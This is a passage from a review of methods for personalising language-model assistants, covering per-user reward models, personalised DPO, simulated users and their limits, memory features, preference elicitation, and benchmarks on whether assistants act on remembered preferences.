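Both models date from 2024, and the later tests used smaller ones. Thonet and colleagues put all of a character's training choices into the prompts of two models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters. The models correctly predicted 41% and 46% of the character's choices in new situations, compared with 33% for guessing. Past choices also helped only a little in Ryan and colleagues' test on PRISM participants. None of these results shows how well the leading models of late 2026 would use ten examples.

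### LoRe and PReF

Two other teams proposed almost the same design in 2025. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the recommendation systems that predict which films a viewer will like. These systems treat the data as a huge, mostly empty table with a row for each viewer and a column for each film. The gaps can be filled in if viewers' tastes follow a few patterns. A language model can write far too many answers for each to have a column, so LoRe calculates the features from the text instead.

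LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so it models each user as a blend of shared reward functions. If one user likes humour and another dislikes it, LoRe needs two features, one that rewards humour and one that penalises it. Eldagla and colleagues showed this on artificial data from users with strongly opposed preferences. With a single feature, LoRe predicted 50.9% of choices, while their own method, which allows negative weights, predicted 89.0%. With two features, LoRe predicted 88.8%.

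Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on 1,000 new simulated users, with nine examples from each. When users' tastes were very diverse, LoRe correctly predicted 93.3% of choices, compared with 86.4% for a pooled model. But each simulated user was a weighted average of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes, so the test favoured it.

On PRISM, LoRe reportedly predicted 71.0% of new participants' choices from about four examples each, ten points more than a pooled model. This figure is unreliable. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's published code stored preferred answers as plain text but rejected answers as programming lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected answer by its punctuation. When they corrected the fault, accuracy in their own run fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than an off-the-shelf reward model. They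 report that the LoRe team confirmed privately that the fault had affected the published accuracies.

The corrected version also shows that sharing features doesn't prevent memorisation. On Community Alignment, LoRe predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but about 61% of new ones. The features contain many adjustable numbers, which can fit the quirks of the training pairs as easily as a separate model for each person can.

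PReF, the system in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, addresses unstable training. Training has to find the features and the weights at the same time, and many combinations give identical predictions. For example, doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged. Training can therefore be unstable and, depending on its random starting point, end in a poor solution. To address this, PReF begins with a table of raters and answer pairs and uses singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra technique, to find the few patterns that best reproduce the recorded choices. It then refines these patterns with the Bradley-Terry formula and penalises large weights.

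This starting step is most useful when several raters have judged the same pairs, as in part of Community Alignment. In HH and PRISM, each prompt has one rater, so each column of the table would have only one entry, and raters would have no pairs in common from which to find a pattern.

### A user embedding inside the assistant

A personal reward model only scores answers, so the developer still has to adapt the assistant to those scores. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) avoids this step with a personalised form of DPO. Its system places a user embedding in front of the prompt, and the model processes it like a few extra words, although it is not readable text. In the main tests on summaries and instructions, the embedding was ten tokens long.

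The embedding is built from shared parts in one of two ways. It can be a common embedding plus a personal adjustment, e(u) = e₀ + o(u). Alternatively, it can be a weighted mix of, say, ten vectors that all users share, which resembles the reward-feature model and needs fewer numbers per person. Training adjusts the embeddings and the assistant together, using each preference pair twice:

loss = α × DPO loss with e(u) + (1 − α) × DPO loss with e₀

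The first term trains the assistant on this user's preferences, and the second trains it on people's preferences in general. With α = 1 the common embedding would get no direct training, and with α = 0 there would be no personalisation. Li and colleagues used 0.5 in their summary and instruction tests. A user who was not in the training data is assigned e₀, possibly with a written description, and so gets roughly what ordinary DPO would provide. The method as tested has no quick way to learn from a new user's first ten choices.

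In one experiment, Li and colleagues took ten raters from the Reddit summary data and replaced their choices with simulated ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The tuned assistant wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the three. The team counts this as a success, because when a rater always picks the shorter text, an empty summary gets the highest reward. But no real person who prefers short summaries wants a blank page, and choices between ordinary summaries contain nothing to rule it out.

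A broader test used the six simulated users of P-SOUPS. GPT-4 judged the personalised answers better than those from ordinary DPO in 91% of comparisons on average. The personalised answers also beat those from an untuned model that had each user's preference written in its prompt, by 70% to 30%. This suggests that learning from choices can work better than a written instruction, at least for the small 2023 model tested, which may not have followed instructions very well.

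On PRISM, personalised DPO won between 62% and 66% of comparisons with ordinary DPO. GPT-4o judged the answers while role-playing each participant, and the main test covered only 76 answers for 20 participants. Ties counted as wins for both sides, so two equally good systems would each score above 50%. A variant without written descriptions of the participants won 65% of comparisons in a larger test with 70 participants.

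### Learning how to adapt

Reward-feature models fit new weights for each new user. Two other methods train a network to take a new user's choices as input and adapt immediately.

Variational preference learning uses an encoder, a network that turns a user's preference pairs into an embedding. The encoder produces a range of plausible embeddings, which should be wide when there is little evidence. Training draws one at random from this range. A reward model then uses the embedding to score answers. Barreto and colleagues compared this with their own method on four simulated raters who were in both systems' training data, and the results were almost the same, at 61.5% and 61.6%.

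Group preference optimisation trains a small network to take a few choices from one person or group and predict the rest of their choices. After training on many different people or groups, the network can do the same for someone new. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

Newer systems combine these ideas. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses an encoder to estimate a new user's weights on a set of shared features. This approach keeps the uncertainty of the variational method and the simple structure of LoRe and PReF. *One Adapts to Any* applies meta-learning to reward models.

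### Asking a language model for the features

Thonet and colleagues designed FaST to find features without using anyone's choices. It needs only one questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, each with several possible answers. GPT-4o reads the whole questionnaire and proposes about 20 properties on which the answers differ, such as humour or playfulness. A small language model then scores every answer from 1 to 5 on each property. When a user has filled in the questionnaire, FaST fits one weight per property to their choices and uses the resulting reward model to train a separate assistant for that person.

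The properties have readable names, so a developer can show users what the system has inferred about them and let them switch parts of it off. Fitting the weights for eight users took about seven seconds on an ordinary processor, while fitting full reward models for the same users took 50 minutes on a high-end graphics chip.

FaST predicted 69.4% of the D&D characters' choices in new situations, compared with 63.9% for a fully retrained reward model of the same size. The team's other dataset has eight simulated users who want explanations that are simple or expert, brief or detailed, and friendly or impersonal. FaST predicted 75.3% of these users' choices among four answers, compared with 72.0% for the reward model, and stayed accurate with as few as 16 questions. GPT-4o had generated the answers, made the users' choices and proposed the features, so the features were likely to match what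 determined the choices, whereas a real person may care about something that GPT-4o would not list.

FaST's advantage was less consistent when the assistants had to write answers themselves. According to an AI judge, its main version beat the untuned model in 80.5% of D&D comparisons, while an assistant trained with ordinary DPO on each character's choices won 74.9%. For the explanations, DPO was slightly ahead, 75.8% to 73.8%.

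### Eight methods on the same data

These results come from different datasets and models, so they can't be compared directly. Dong and colleagues ran eight methods on the three datasets whose levels of disagreement they had measured, mostly using Llama 2, a model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters. Their "personalised reward model" applies Li and colleagues' user embedding and mixed loss to a reward model. These are the percentages of correct predictions with the most training data, for users whom the systems had seen before:

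| Method | Personal-LLM (simulated) | Reddit TL;DR (real) | P-SOUPS (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62 | 65 | 51 |
| Three similar past choices in the prompt | 51 | 49 | 48 |
| Pooled reward model | 74 | 64 | 49 |
| User's code number in the prompt | 72 | 61 | 50 |
| Variational preference learning | 74 | 64 | 62 |
| Group preference optimisation | 81 | 59 | 51 |
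| One reward model per user | 86 | 62 | 80 |
| Personalised reward model | 88 | 68 | 86 |

On P-SOUPS, where users disagree most, the personalised reward model beat the version with code numbers in the prompt by 36 percentage points. It also beat separate models for each user by six points on both P-SOUPS and the Reddit data, and by two on Personal-LLM.

Having less data did not make borrowing from others more useful, although one might expect it to. With 1,000 training samples instead of tens of thousands, the personalised reward model matched separate models on Personal-LLM, beat them by one point on the Reddit data, and fell far behind on P-SOUPS, scoring 55% against their 74%. Each dataset has only five to eight users, so the model had few other people to learn from, and the P-SOUPS users are direct opposites of one another. A shared model may need a lot of data to learn that the same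 answer can be good for one user and bad for another.

New users produced a different ranking. The team gave each system 30, 100 or 300 pairs from a new Personal-LLM user:

| Method | 30 pairs | 100 pairs | 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model, unchanged | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Pooled model with extra training on the new user's pairs | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Reward model of the most similar existing user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
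| Group preference optimisation | 83% | 85% | 85% |

With only 30 pairs, group preference optimisation came within two points of the 85% reached by a separate model trained on the new user's full data. Extra training on a few pairs made the pooled model slightly worse. The test leaves out the personalised reward model, the best method for existing users, because it has no built-in way to add new users.

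Averages also hide large differences between users. For the Personal-LLM user who usually disagrees with the majority, the pooled model was right 35% of the time, a separate model 71% and the personalised reward model 57%. The personalised reward model did better than separate models for six of the other seven users, so sharing data helped most users but pulled predictions for this one towards the majority. Group preference optimisation predicted this user's choices best, at 81%, but did worse than guessing for two others. Variational preference learning had exactly the same accuracy as the pooled model for all eight users, which suggests that it was not using the information about who was choosing.

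### Simulated tastes and real ones

Most of the strongest results come from simulated users, who never contradict themselves and whose tastes often follow the same formula as the method being tested. Barreto and colleagues, for example, simulated users who chose by adding up likes and dislikes, as a reward-feature model does. They also tried eight existing reward models as stand-ins for users, because these were trained on real people's preferences. Their method matched or beat a pooled model in most cases, but only after they removed every pair on which two or fewer stand-ins disagreed with the majority.

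Barreto and colleagues expect the advantage to be larger with real people, because each existing reward model averages out the differences between many people. Results from real raters don't support this so far. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, the best personalised method beat the pooled model by four points on the Reddit data, and the existing reward model by three. Eldagla and colleagues used much the same kind of model as Barreto and colleagues and found no benefit from personal weights on either PRISM or Community Alignment. The weights their model fitted for different people all pointed in nearly the same direction.

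## Can simulated people supply the missing data?

A simulated user is a language model or scoring rule that chooses between answers in place of a person. It works quickly and has no privacy to protect. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of generating a whole simulated conversation at about 25 cents. A Community Alignment rater would earn more than that for a single one-minute comparison. But whoever builds a simulated user has to decide how people differ before any data exists, so the data can only show differences that the builder or the underlying models supplied.

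### How to make up a preference

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the P-SOUPS data, in which users disagree about almost everything. The researchers wrote three pairs of opposing instructions. One pair covers difficulty, with answers that an elementary school pupil could follow or that only a PhD student in the field could. Another covers concise or very informative answers, and the third covers friendly, funny answers or unfriendly ones. A language model answered 10,000 prompts under these instructions, and GPT-4 picked the answer that followed a given instruction better. Taking one instruction from each pair gives eight kinds of user, such as someone who wants concise, friendly answers at PhD level.

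This design assumes that people differ on a few known qualities and want one extreme of each. Nobody in the data wants a moderately detailed answer, and few real people would ask for an unfriendly one.

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, avoided describing people at all. They collected 10,402 open-ended prompts, each with answers from eight leading language models of the time, and scored every answer with ten existing reward models. A simulated user is a list of ten weights that add up to one:

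r(x, y, u) = w₁(u) × r₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀(u) × r₁₀(x, y)

Suppose a simulated user puts 70% of the weight on a reward model that scores answer A one point above answer B, and 30% on one that scores B two points above A. A's weighted score is higher by 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so the user picks A. With weights of 60% and 40%, the user would pick B. A developer can create as many simulated users as they want by drawing the weights at random.

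These users disagree with each other more than users simulated from descriptions do. One answer won a majority among 1,000 users built from mixtures for only about half of the prompts, compared with nearly 90% when the team instead prompted a reward model to judge as each of 500 described people. But the mixtures can't represent every preference. No weight can be negative, so if all ten reward models score A above B, every possible user prefers A. Developers generally train reward models on pooled choices, so if pooling has removed a minority preference from all ten, mixing them can't restore it.

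Zollo and colleagues also tested their simulated population on survey questions that Americans had answered. Its spread of opinions scored 0.839 for similarity to the American public's, where 1 is a perfect match, and it represented 59 of 60 demographic groups better than the language models in an earlier study. But a population can have the right spread of opinions even if none of its members resembles a real person.

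The most common approach is to describe a person and have a language model play them. For *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) created 1,586 imaginary Americans. They started from individual census records, added personality traits, values and quirks, and had GPT-4 fill in details such as lifestyle. GPT-4 then answered controversial questions from PRISM without seeing a description of any person, and rewrote each answer to suit one of the imaginary people. The dataset records the rewritten answer as the preferred one, without anyone choosing between the two. It has 200 pairs per person, or 317,200 in total. When GPT-4 later played these people and chose between the answers, it picked the rewritten one 96% of the time.

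To check GPT-4's role-play, the team asked 80 people to imitate 20 of the described people and choose between answers. Agreement between their choices and GPT-4's was mostly 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that people and GPT-4 read a description the same way, but not much evidence about whether a real person who fits the description would make those choices, because the participants were acting too.

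*WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) made this easier to check by simulating 50 famous people whose views are on record. Human annotators agreed with 78% of the choices GPT-4 made on behalf of these people. Even so, the team claims only that the simulations are consistent, not that they are faithful to the real people.

*From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) started from text that real people had written. Its dataset, AlignX, has 1.3 million examples, 1.23 million of them from Reddit. Language models rated replies on 90 dimensions, including agreeableness and approach to conflict. For each post, the team took two contrasting replies, labelled one as preferred, and then built a matching user from other posts and replies whose ratings pointed the same way. Each "user" is therefore a composite of several people, selected because they seem to agree.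 Like Tencent's role data, the method assumes that people want an assistant to write as they do.

| Dataset | What the simulated user consists of | What decides the choice | Assumption about how people differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | One instruction from each of three opposed pairs | GPT-4 applies the instruction | On a few known qualities, always at an extreme |
| PersonalLLM | Weights on ten reward models | The weighted score | In how they blend ten existing tastes |
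| PERSONA | A description based on census records | The answer rewritten for that person wins | In ways that follow from a description |
| AlignX | Similar posts by different people | The team labels one reply, then finds posts to fit | In the same way as their writing differs |

All four also treat a user as consistent, or very nearly so, which real people are not.

### From a million synthetic preferences to 50 people

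Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) tested in *FSPO* whether a system trained only on simulated users would work for real ones. They borrowed the idea from robotics, where a robot trained in varied simulated worlds may handle the real world as one more variation. They generated about 1.38 million examples for three tasks: writing reviews in a user's style, explaining things at a user's level of education, and answering everyday questions for 1,500 simulated people, each defined by a description. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, to tailor its answer to a new question using a few of the user's choices included in its prompt.

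Singh and colleagues consider two properties of the data essential, one of which is diversity. A model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical in meaning. To get more varied answers, the team first asked for several viewpoints on a question, such as learning to cook from videos, from a recipe book or in a class, and then for an answer from each viewpoint. Doing this with several different models reduced the similarity to 0.71.

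The other property is self-consistency. If a description doesn't mention diet, the model playing that person may choose vegan recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. When a description left a choice open, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a line to the description that would settle similar choices. The team also showed each pair in both orders and discarded the pair if the choice changed.

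Filling in the descriptions reduced the entropy of the simulated users' choices from 0.64 to 0.13. Entropy is zero when a user always makes the same choice and 0.69 when it chooses at random. For a single pair, the reduction corresponds to moving from a split of about 66% to 34% to one of about 97% to 3%. The refined users are therefore far more consistent than people, which makes their preferences easier to learn but less realistic.

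For the human test, Singh and colleagues recruited 50 paid participants online, evenly split by gender and continent. For each of nine questions, participants chose between two answers. The system used each person's choices to answer 11 new questions, and that person compared its answers with those of a model given no information about them. The team matched the answers for length, format and number of viewpoints.

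| FSPO compared with | Judge | FSPO preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model, average of all three tasks | GPT-4o, given the simulated user's description | 87% |
| Untuned model, everyday questions only | GPT-4o, given the simulated user's description | 82.6% |
| Untuned model, everyday questions only | 50 people | 68.2% |
| Model trained to imitate the preferred answers | 50 people | 72.3% |

The team's headline figures are 87% with synthetic users and 70% with real ones, but the 87% includes tasks that the real users never saw. On everyday questions alone, the system beat the untuned model 82.6% of the time with synthetic users and 68.2% with real users. The synthetic figure rose to 90.3% when the system wrote a description of the user before answering. The system kept most of its advantage with real users, which is encouraging because it had never learned from a person's choices.

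That advantage may have come partly from training data that taught FSPO to write better answers for everyone, rather than from personalisation. Singh and colleagues also trained a pooled model on the same synthetic preferences, and it beat the untuned model 72.4% of the time with synthetic users, but the 50 participants never compared it with FSPO. They also never saw a model trained on less diverse or less consistent data, so the test doesn't show how much diversity or consistency matters to real users. The questions were mostly requests for recommendations, because the team avoided politics and values.

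Real survey answers may be a better starting point than invented people for data on values. In a test on India, *PLURAL* (2026) found that preference data built from an international values survey aligned models more effectively than data built from PersonaHub, a large collection of made-up personas. PersonaHub had only about 1,300 personas connected to India, enough for about 5,500 preference pairs.

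FSPO aims for consistent simulated users, but Ma and colleagues make theirs commit typing errors, leave out important details, change their minds and contradict themselves, because a deployed assistant has to cope with all of this. Human judges rated the errors 4.94 out of 5 for plausibility. But language models scored how well the resulting system personalised its answers, so its benefit to real users is still unknown.

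### GPT-4o plays the PRISM participants

Kirk and colleagues tested whether simulated users would rank AI models the same way as the particular people they represented. Returning PRISM participants each talked with four models and ranked them. GPT-4o played the same participants, using their demographic details, their description of their values and their instructions for an AI. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations with the four models and then ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with them on the same broad theme, such as a controversial topic, before ranking them. The team compared GPT-4o's rankings with 1,855 rankings by 497 participants.

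On average, GPT-4o's rankings closely matched those of real users. The team combined all the rankings into one overall score per model. Scores from simulated and real users correlated at 0.99 when GPT-4o read the real conversations and 0.98 when it held its own. A correlation based on only four models is easy to overrate, but GPT-4o also put the models in nearly the right order. Using its own conversations, it reproduced the real users' order exactly. Using the real conversations, it swapped the top two, placing the model trained on pooled choices above the one personalised to each participant.

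It did much worse at predicting individuals. The team measured rank agreement as the share of model pairs in the same order in two rankings, minus the share in opposite orders. The benchmark was each participant's consistency with their own ratings.

| Compared with the participant's ranking | Rank agreement | Model pairs in the same order (approximate) | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |
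| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o after reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

When GPT-4o held its own conversations, its choice of a participant's favourite model was no more accurate than naming the most popular model every time, which would have been right in about a third of cases.

Simulated rankings can be accurate on average but poor at predicting individual choices, because errors in different directions cancel out over many rankings. For example, GPT-4o favored whichever model came first. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model best in 44.9% of trials and the last model best in only 7.2%, while people chose each position between 23% and 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the models, so this bias gave none of them an overall advantage, but it still distorted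 many individual rankings. Shuffling therefore helps when comparing models, but it doesn't fix personal training data, where every wrong choice is recorded as a particular person's preference.

The simulated participants also discussed a narrower range of topics. They favoured perennial debates such as remote work and universal basic income. Only real participants brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or news from after GPT-4o's training. The simulated conversations were most alike on emotional wellbeing, the topic where the real ones varied most.

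Simulated users also flattered the assistant more than people did, averaging 3.41 on a ten-point scale of flattery and excessive agreement, compared with 1.18 for people. They wrote in polished prose and often recited their own profiles. In human conversations, flattery by either side tended to produce more from the other, but in simulated ones the assistant became less flattering after the user became more so. A developer who tested only with simulated users could therefore miss a cycle of growing sycophancy that occurs with real people.

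### Good enough for comparing methods?

Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their simulated users behave like people. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that drove progress in image recognition even though telling 120 breeds of dog apart is not a realistic task. An artificial benchmark can still show which methods work better. Developers also need simulated users because they can't recruit hundreds of people each time they adjust a method, and, as Castricato and colleagues point out, a fixed set of human choices can't be used to judge the new answers a new model writes.

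This is a reasonable defence where the differences between methods are large. GPT-4o correctly ranked both of Kirk and colleagues' fine-tuned models above the untuned and prompted ones. The defence is weaker when methods perform similarly, as personalised and pooled training did among real participants. GPT-4o put those two in the wrong order after reading the real conversations.

Jang and colleagues' results show a similar reversal. To serve their eight kinds of user, they either averaged the parameters of models trained on separate instructions or trained a single model on every combination. GPT-4 preferred the averaged models, which won 55.2% of comparisons across all rivals, against 52.5% for the single model. When 24 crowdworkers judged instead, the single model came first, with 58.7% against 55.3% for the averaged models.

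Better simulators may narrow these gaps. Kirk and colleagues describe their own method as widely used but naive, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The gaps may exist partly because developers train models such as GPT-4o to be good assistants, which makes them unconvincing users. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) cites evidence of this mismatch, and evidence that a smaller model trained to imitate users can outperform the leading general-purpose models.

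*HumanLM* (2026) describes a simulator that learns from people's real responses. Before it replies as a particular person, it writes down what that person probably believes and feels. On data from 26,000 people, it scored 16.3% higher than the best alternative when a language model judged how well its replies matched the real ones. In a live study with 111 participants, its replies were also the most similar to what the participants said. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has the simulator rate each of the assistant's answers before responding, using only things a user could notice, such as whether the answer followed all the instructions.

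But imitating what someone would write is a different task from predicting which answer they would prefer, and progress in simulating people has been uneven. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) cites a test of 45 models in which even the strong ones didn't reliably simulate groups of people.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) addresses preferences directly by giving a language model examples of one rater's past judgements, along with the rater's reasons and records of how they used the interface. The model first predicts whether the rater would have any preference between two answers, then which one they would choose. This allows for indifference, which most simulated users lack. But the method needs judgements from the person it simulates, so at best it can add to a small amount of existing personal data, and it can't provide the first judgements for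 a new user.

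## Can an assistant learn from what users say and do instead?

Assistants on the market get most of their information about a user from that user's own words, without collecting preference pairs. The model's parameters stay the same for everyone, but the context (the text the model processes before it answers) changes. For example, a patient might write the standing instruction "explain medical terms and tell me what to do next", which the software then places before every question the patient asks, including one about an HbA1c of 6.1%.

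Putting information about the user in the prompt works from the first conversation, and the user can edit that text. Gârbacea finds this approach attractive when storing separate parameters for each user isn't feasible. But a long history has to be condensed to fit, which loses detail, and she thinks prompts can guide surface behaviour more easily than they can change how a model reasons.

### Notes, summaries and retrieval

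Standing instructions, which OpenAI calls custom instructions, contain only what a user thinks to write down. Memory features add information from conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes three generations of this feature in ChatGPT. From April 2024, ChatGPT could save short notes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. Details it didn't save were unavailable in later conversations, and the notes went out of date. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI as saying that notes could also contradict one another.

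In April 2025, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that writes memories from past chats without the user having to ask. It supplemented the saved notes but wasn't good enough to replace them. The redesign of June 2026 relies on a new version of dreaming, which also revises memories as time passes. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT has stored, correct it, and tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when.

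Aesop Academy (2026) reports that factual recall in OpenAI's own tests rose from 67.9% with the 2025 system to 82.8% with the new one. These tests check whether an answer correctly uses a fact about the user, not whether the user likes the answer better.

Other companies offer similar features, and users can now move their memories between assistants. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, describes a tool that Google launched in March 2026 to import memories from other assistants into Gemini as a block of text. A system assembles that text from asides over months of chats, and Gaertner warns that it contains more of the system's interpretations than the user's words.

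Memory systems often use retrieval to decide which stored remarks to put in the context. The system compares a new request with every stored remark, by shared words or similar meaning, and adds the closest matches. The closest match isn't always the useful one. In an example from *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026), a user asks for the name of the company owned by someone whose hobby is fitness. The top result of a similarity search is a remark that the user's cousin loves working out, but the company's name is in another remark, which doesn't mention fitness.

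### Asking the user

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people about their preferences. In one version, GPT-4 made up examples for the person to judge, such as an article they might want to read. In the others, it asked yes-or-no or open-ended questions. It based each new question on the whole exchange so far, so it could follow up on an unclear reply. GPT-4 then used the transcript to predict the person's decisions in new cases.

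The researchers wanted to minimise a weighted sum of two costs:

α × (the user's time and effort) + β × (the gap between the model's predictions and the user's decisions)

In the experiment, 388 people each spent five minutes on one of three subjects: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some answered GPT-4's questions, while others wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled ready-made examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers, and its score was the probability it gave to the real answer. If it gave "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the person said no, it scored 0.2.

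The interviews were often more informative than the paragraphs or the labels, and participants found that they took less effort. At the study's average pay of $12 an hour, a five-minute interview cost $1, compared with $20 for 100 one-minute comparisons. But each interview covered only one narrow subject, which is closer to a single task than to everything a person might ask an assistant.

Participants who wrote their own paragraphs also overestimated how much they had covered. Their average rating of how well the paragraph captured their preferences fell from 5.3 to 3.9 after they saw the test cases. For example, someone who writes that they enjoy articles about tennis may not think to say whether they follow the professional circuit or want to improve their serve, but a question can prompt them to.

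Questions are less useful for preferences that people can't put into words. The nine experts who scored business proposals stated their criteria, but in most cases using those criteria made predictions of their scores worse. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) estimates the size of the unstated part of people's preferences by comparing a model trained directly on their judgements with one limited to written criteria. Where the gap was large, it was spread over many items that looked alike, so it is hard to find one more rule that would close it.

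A system can also infer preferences from a user's choices and then ask the user to check them. *From Weights to Words* (2026) turns a model of someone's choices into plain sentences that the person can affirm or remove, and tests this on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people for each. Spotting a wrong sentence about yourself is easier than writing a complete and accurate description from scratch.

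### Edits and writing samples

When a user corrects a draft, the draft and the corrected version form a preference pair without any extra work from the user. Suppose a nurse asks for a leaflet on blood tests, changes "glycated haemoglobin" to "average blood sugar" and deletes the last paragraph. The two versions are otherwise identical, so the pair shows exactly what she objected to. In an ordinary preference pair, the answers differ in many ways, any of which could explain the choice.

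An edit shows much less about the text the nurse left alone. She may have liked it or thought it not worth fixing. An assistant also has to work out which situations the correction applies to. She wants plain words in a leaflet for patients, but probably not in answers to her own questions.

*ProcessPrefBench* tests whether assistants apply a user's correction to the new tasks where it is relevant. It uses real people's sessions with tools including the programming assistants Claude Code and Codex. The person who made the correction judges whether it should improve the answer to a later request that doesn't repeat it. An answer scores 0 if it ignores or contradicts the preference, 1 if the change is only cosmetic, and 2 if the preference changes the answer's reasoning, organisation, conclusion or delivery. A separate score records whether the answer does the task, so a personalised but useless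 answer doesn't count as a success.

A developer can also use writing samples, either by putting a few of a person's emails in the context as examples or by treating each email as preferred to whatever the model would have written in its place. Five emails, each paired with ten model drafts, give 50 preference pairs. These are much less informative than 50 separate choices because they all depend on the same five texts. If all five emails are apologies, for example, the model may learn to apologise rather than to write like that person.

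The best-known benchmark for this kind of evidence is LaMP, which gives a model a person's past texts and ratings. Its tasks include writing headlines and email subject lines as that person would. Gârbacea reports that personalised models outperform others on LaMP by 15–30%. This is good evidence that such data helps a model draft text in someone's name, but weaker evidence that it shows what the person wants to read. Someone who writes short, blunt emails may still want a patient explanation of a blood test.

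### Reading the conversation

Users also react to answers. They thank the assistant, complain, rephrase the question or leave. Ma and colleagues turn these reactions into training labels with a simple rule:

label = 0 if the user sends a follow-up request or correction, and 1 if the conversation ends

They use the labels to train a system that infers a user's profile from earlier conversations and rewrites new prompts to match it, without changing the assistant. The rule is accurate in their simulations because the simulated user stops exactly when satisfied. Real people also ask follow-up questions out of interest, and some give up without saying so. Suppose half of all answers are satisfactory, and users follow up on 80% of the bad answers and 40% of the good ones. Then a third of the follow-ups come from satisfied users, and a quarter of the users who stop are dissatisfied.

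An explicit correction shows what a user wants more clearly than a follow-up alone. Users can also reveal useful information in remarks that aren't about the assistant. For example, someone who asks for help with an email that mentions sneezing and a meeting moved indoors has unintentionally revealed a probable pollen allergy.

| Evidence | Effort for the user | What it shows clearly | What it misses |
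|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | About a minute each | Which of two answers the person preferred | The reason |
| Standing instructions | A few minutes, plus updates | Wishes the person is aware of | Anything they didn't think of or can't express |
| Answers to questions | About five minutes per subject | Wishes the person can state when prompted | Tacit preferences, and subjects nobody asked about |
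| Edits | None beyond the edit | Exactly what the person changed | Whether they liked the rest, and where else the change applies |
| Writing samples | Finding a few texts | How the person writes | What they like to read |
| Reactions and remarks | None | Explicit complaints and corrections | Silent dissatisfaction, and hints the system overlooks |

### Recalling a preference without acting on it

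In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested how well assistants use what they pick up in conversation. They took 1,000 preferences of 50 simulated people and wrote each into the person's chat history in three ways: as a direct statement, as a detail in a request about something else, or as a pattern of behaviour that the assistant had to interpret. One test asked for the preference outright ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?"). Another gave the assistant a task where the preference should matter, such as planning a spring picnic. GPT-5 judged whether the answer took more account of the preference than the same assistant's answer without the chat history.

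| How the user revealed the preference | GPT-4o recalled it | GPT-4o acted on it | Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled it | Gemini 3.1 Flash acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | 99.0% | 37.7% | 99.5% | 71.9% |
| Detail in another request | 37.2% | 22.7% | 56.1% | 37.6% |
| Pattern of behaviour | 60.7% | 27.4% | 80.9% | 50.8% |

Both models recalled direct statements almost perfectly but often planned the picnic without using them. Details users mentioned in passing were the hardest to recall, even harder than unspoken patterns, because the conversation was about something else. The best of the 16 systems, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall.

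To find out why, Feng and colleagues examined 722 failures by Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations. Giving the model the original conversation containing the preference fixed 31% of the failures, so retrieval had missed the preference in those cases. Replacing the conversation with a plain sentence stating the preference, such as "This user has a pollen allergy", fixed another 53%. The remaining 16% failed even with that sentence in the context.

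A short, clear note therefore seems much easier for a model to use than a transcript. Mem0 raised the share of recalled preferences that GPT-4o-mini acted on from 16.3% to 54.6%. That model dates from 2024, and newer ones may need less help. The test may also undercount successes, because an answer that would have suited the user without the history can't improve with it. Still, the rates were lowest for health, followed by therapy and emotional matters, and ignoring a user's circumstances in these areas can do real harm.

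### Applying a preference where it doesn't belong

Making assistants follow stored preferences more faithfully can also make them apply those preferences where they don't belong. *PairPref* tested eight models on pairs of situations in which a preference suited only one, and found that they applied it in both in 71–92% of cases. *BenchPreS* tests messages to third parties, where a user's preferences may be out of place, such as a taste for jokes in a letter to the tax office. Models that followed preferences more strongly also applied them more often where they shouldn't. A benchmark that only rewards following preferences can therefore favour a model that follows them indiscriminately.

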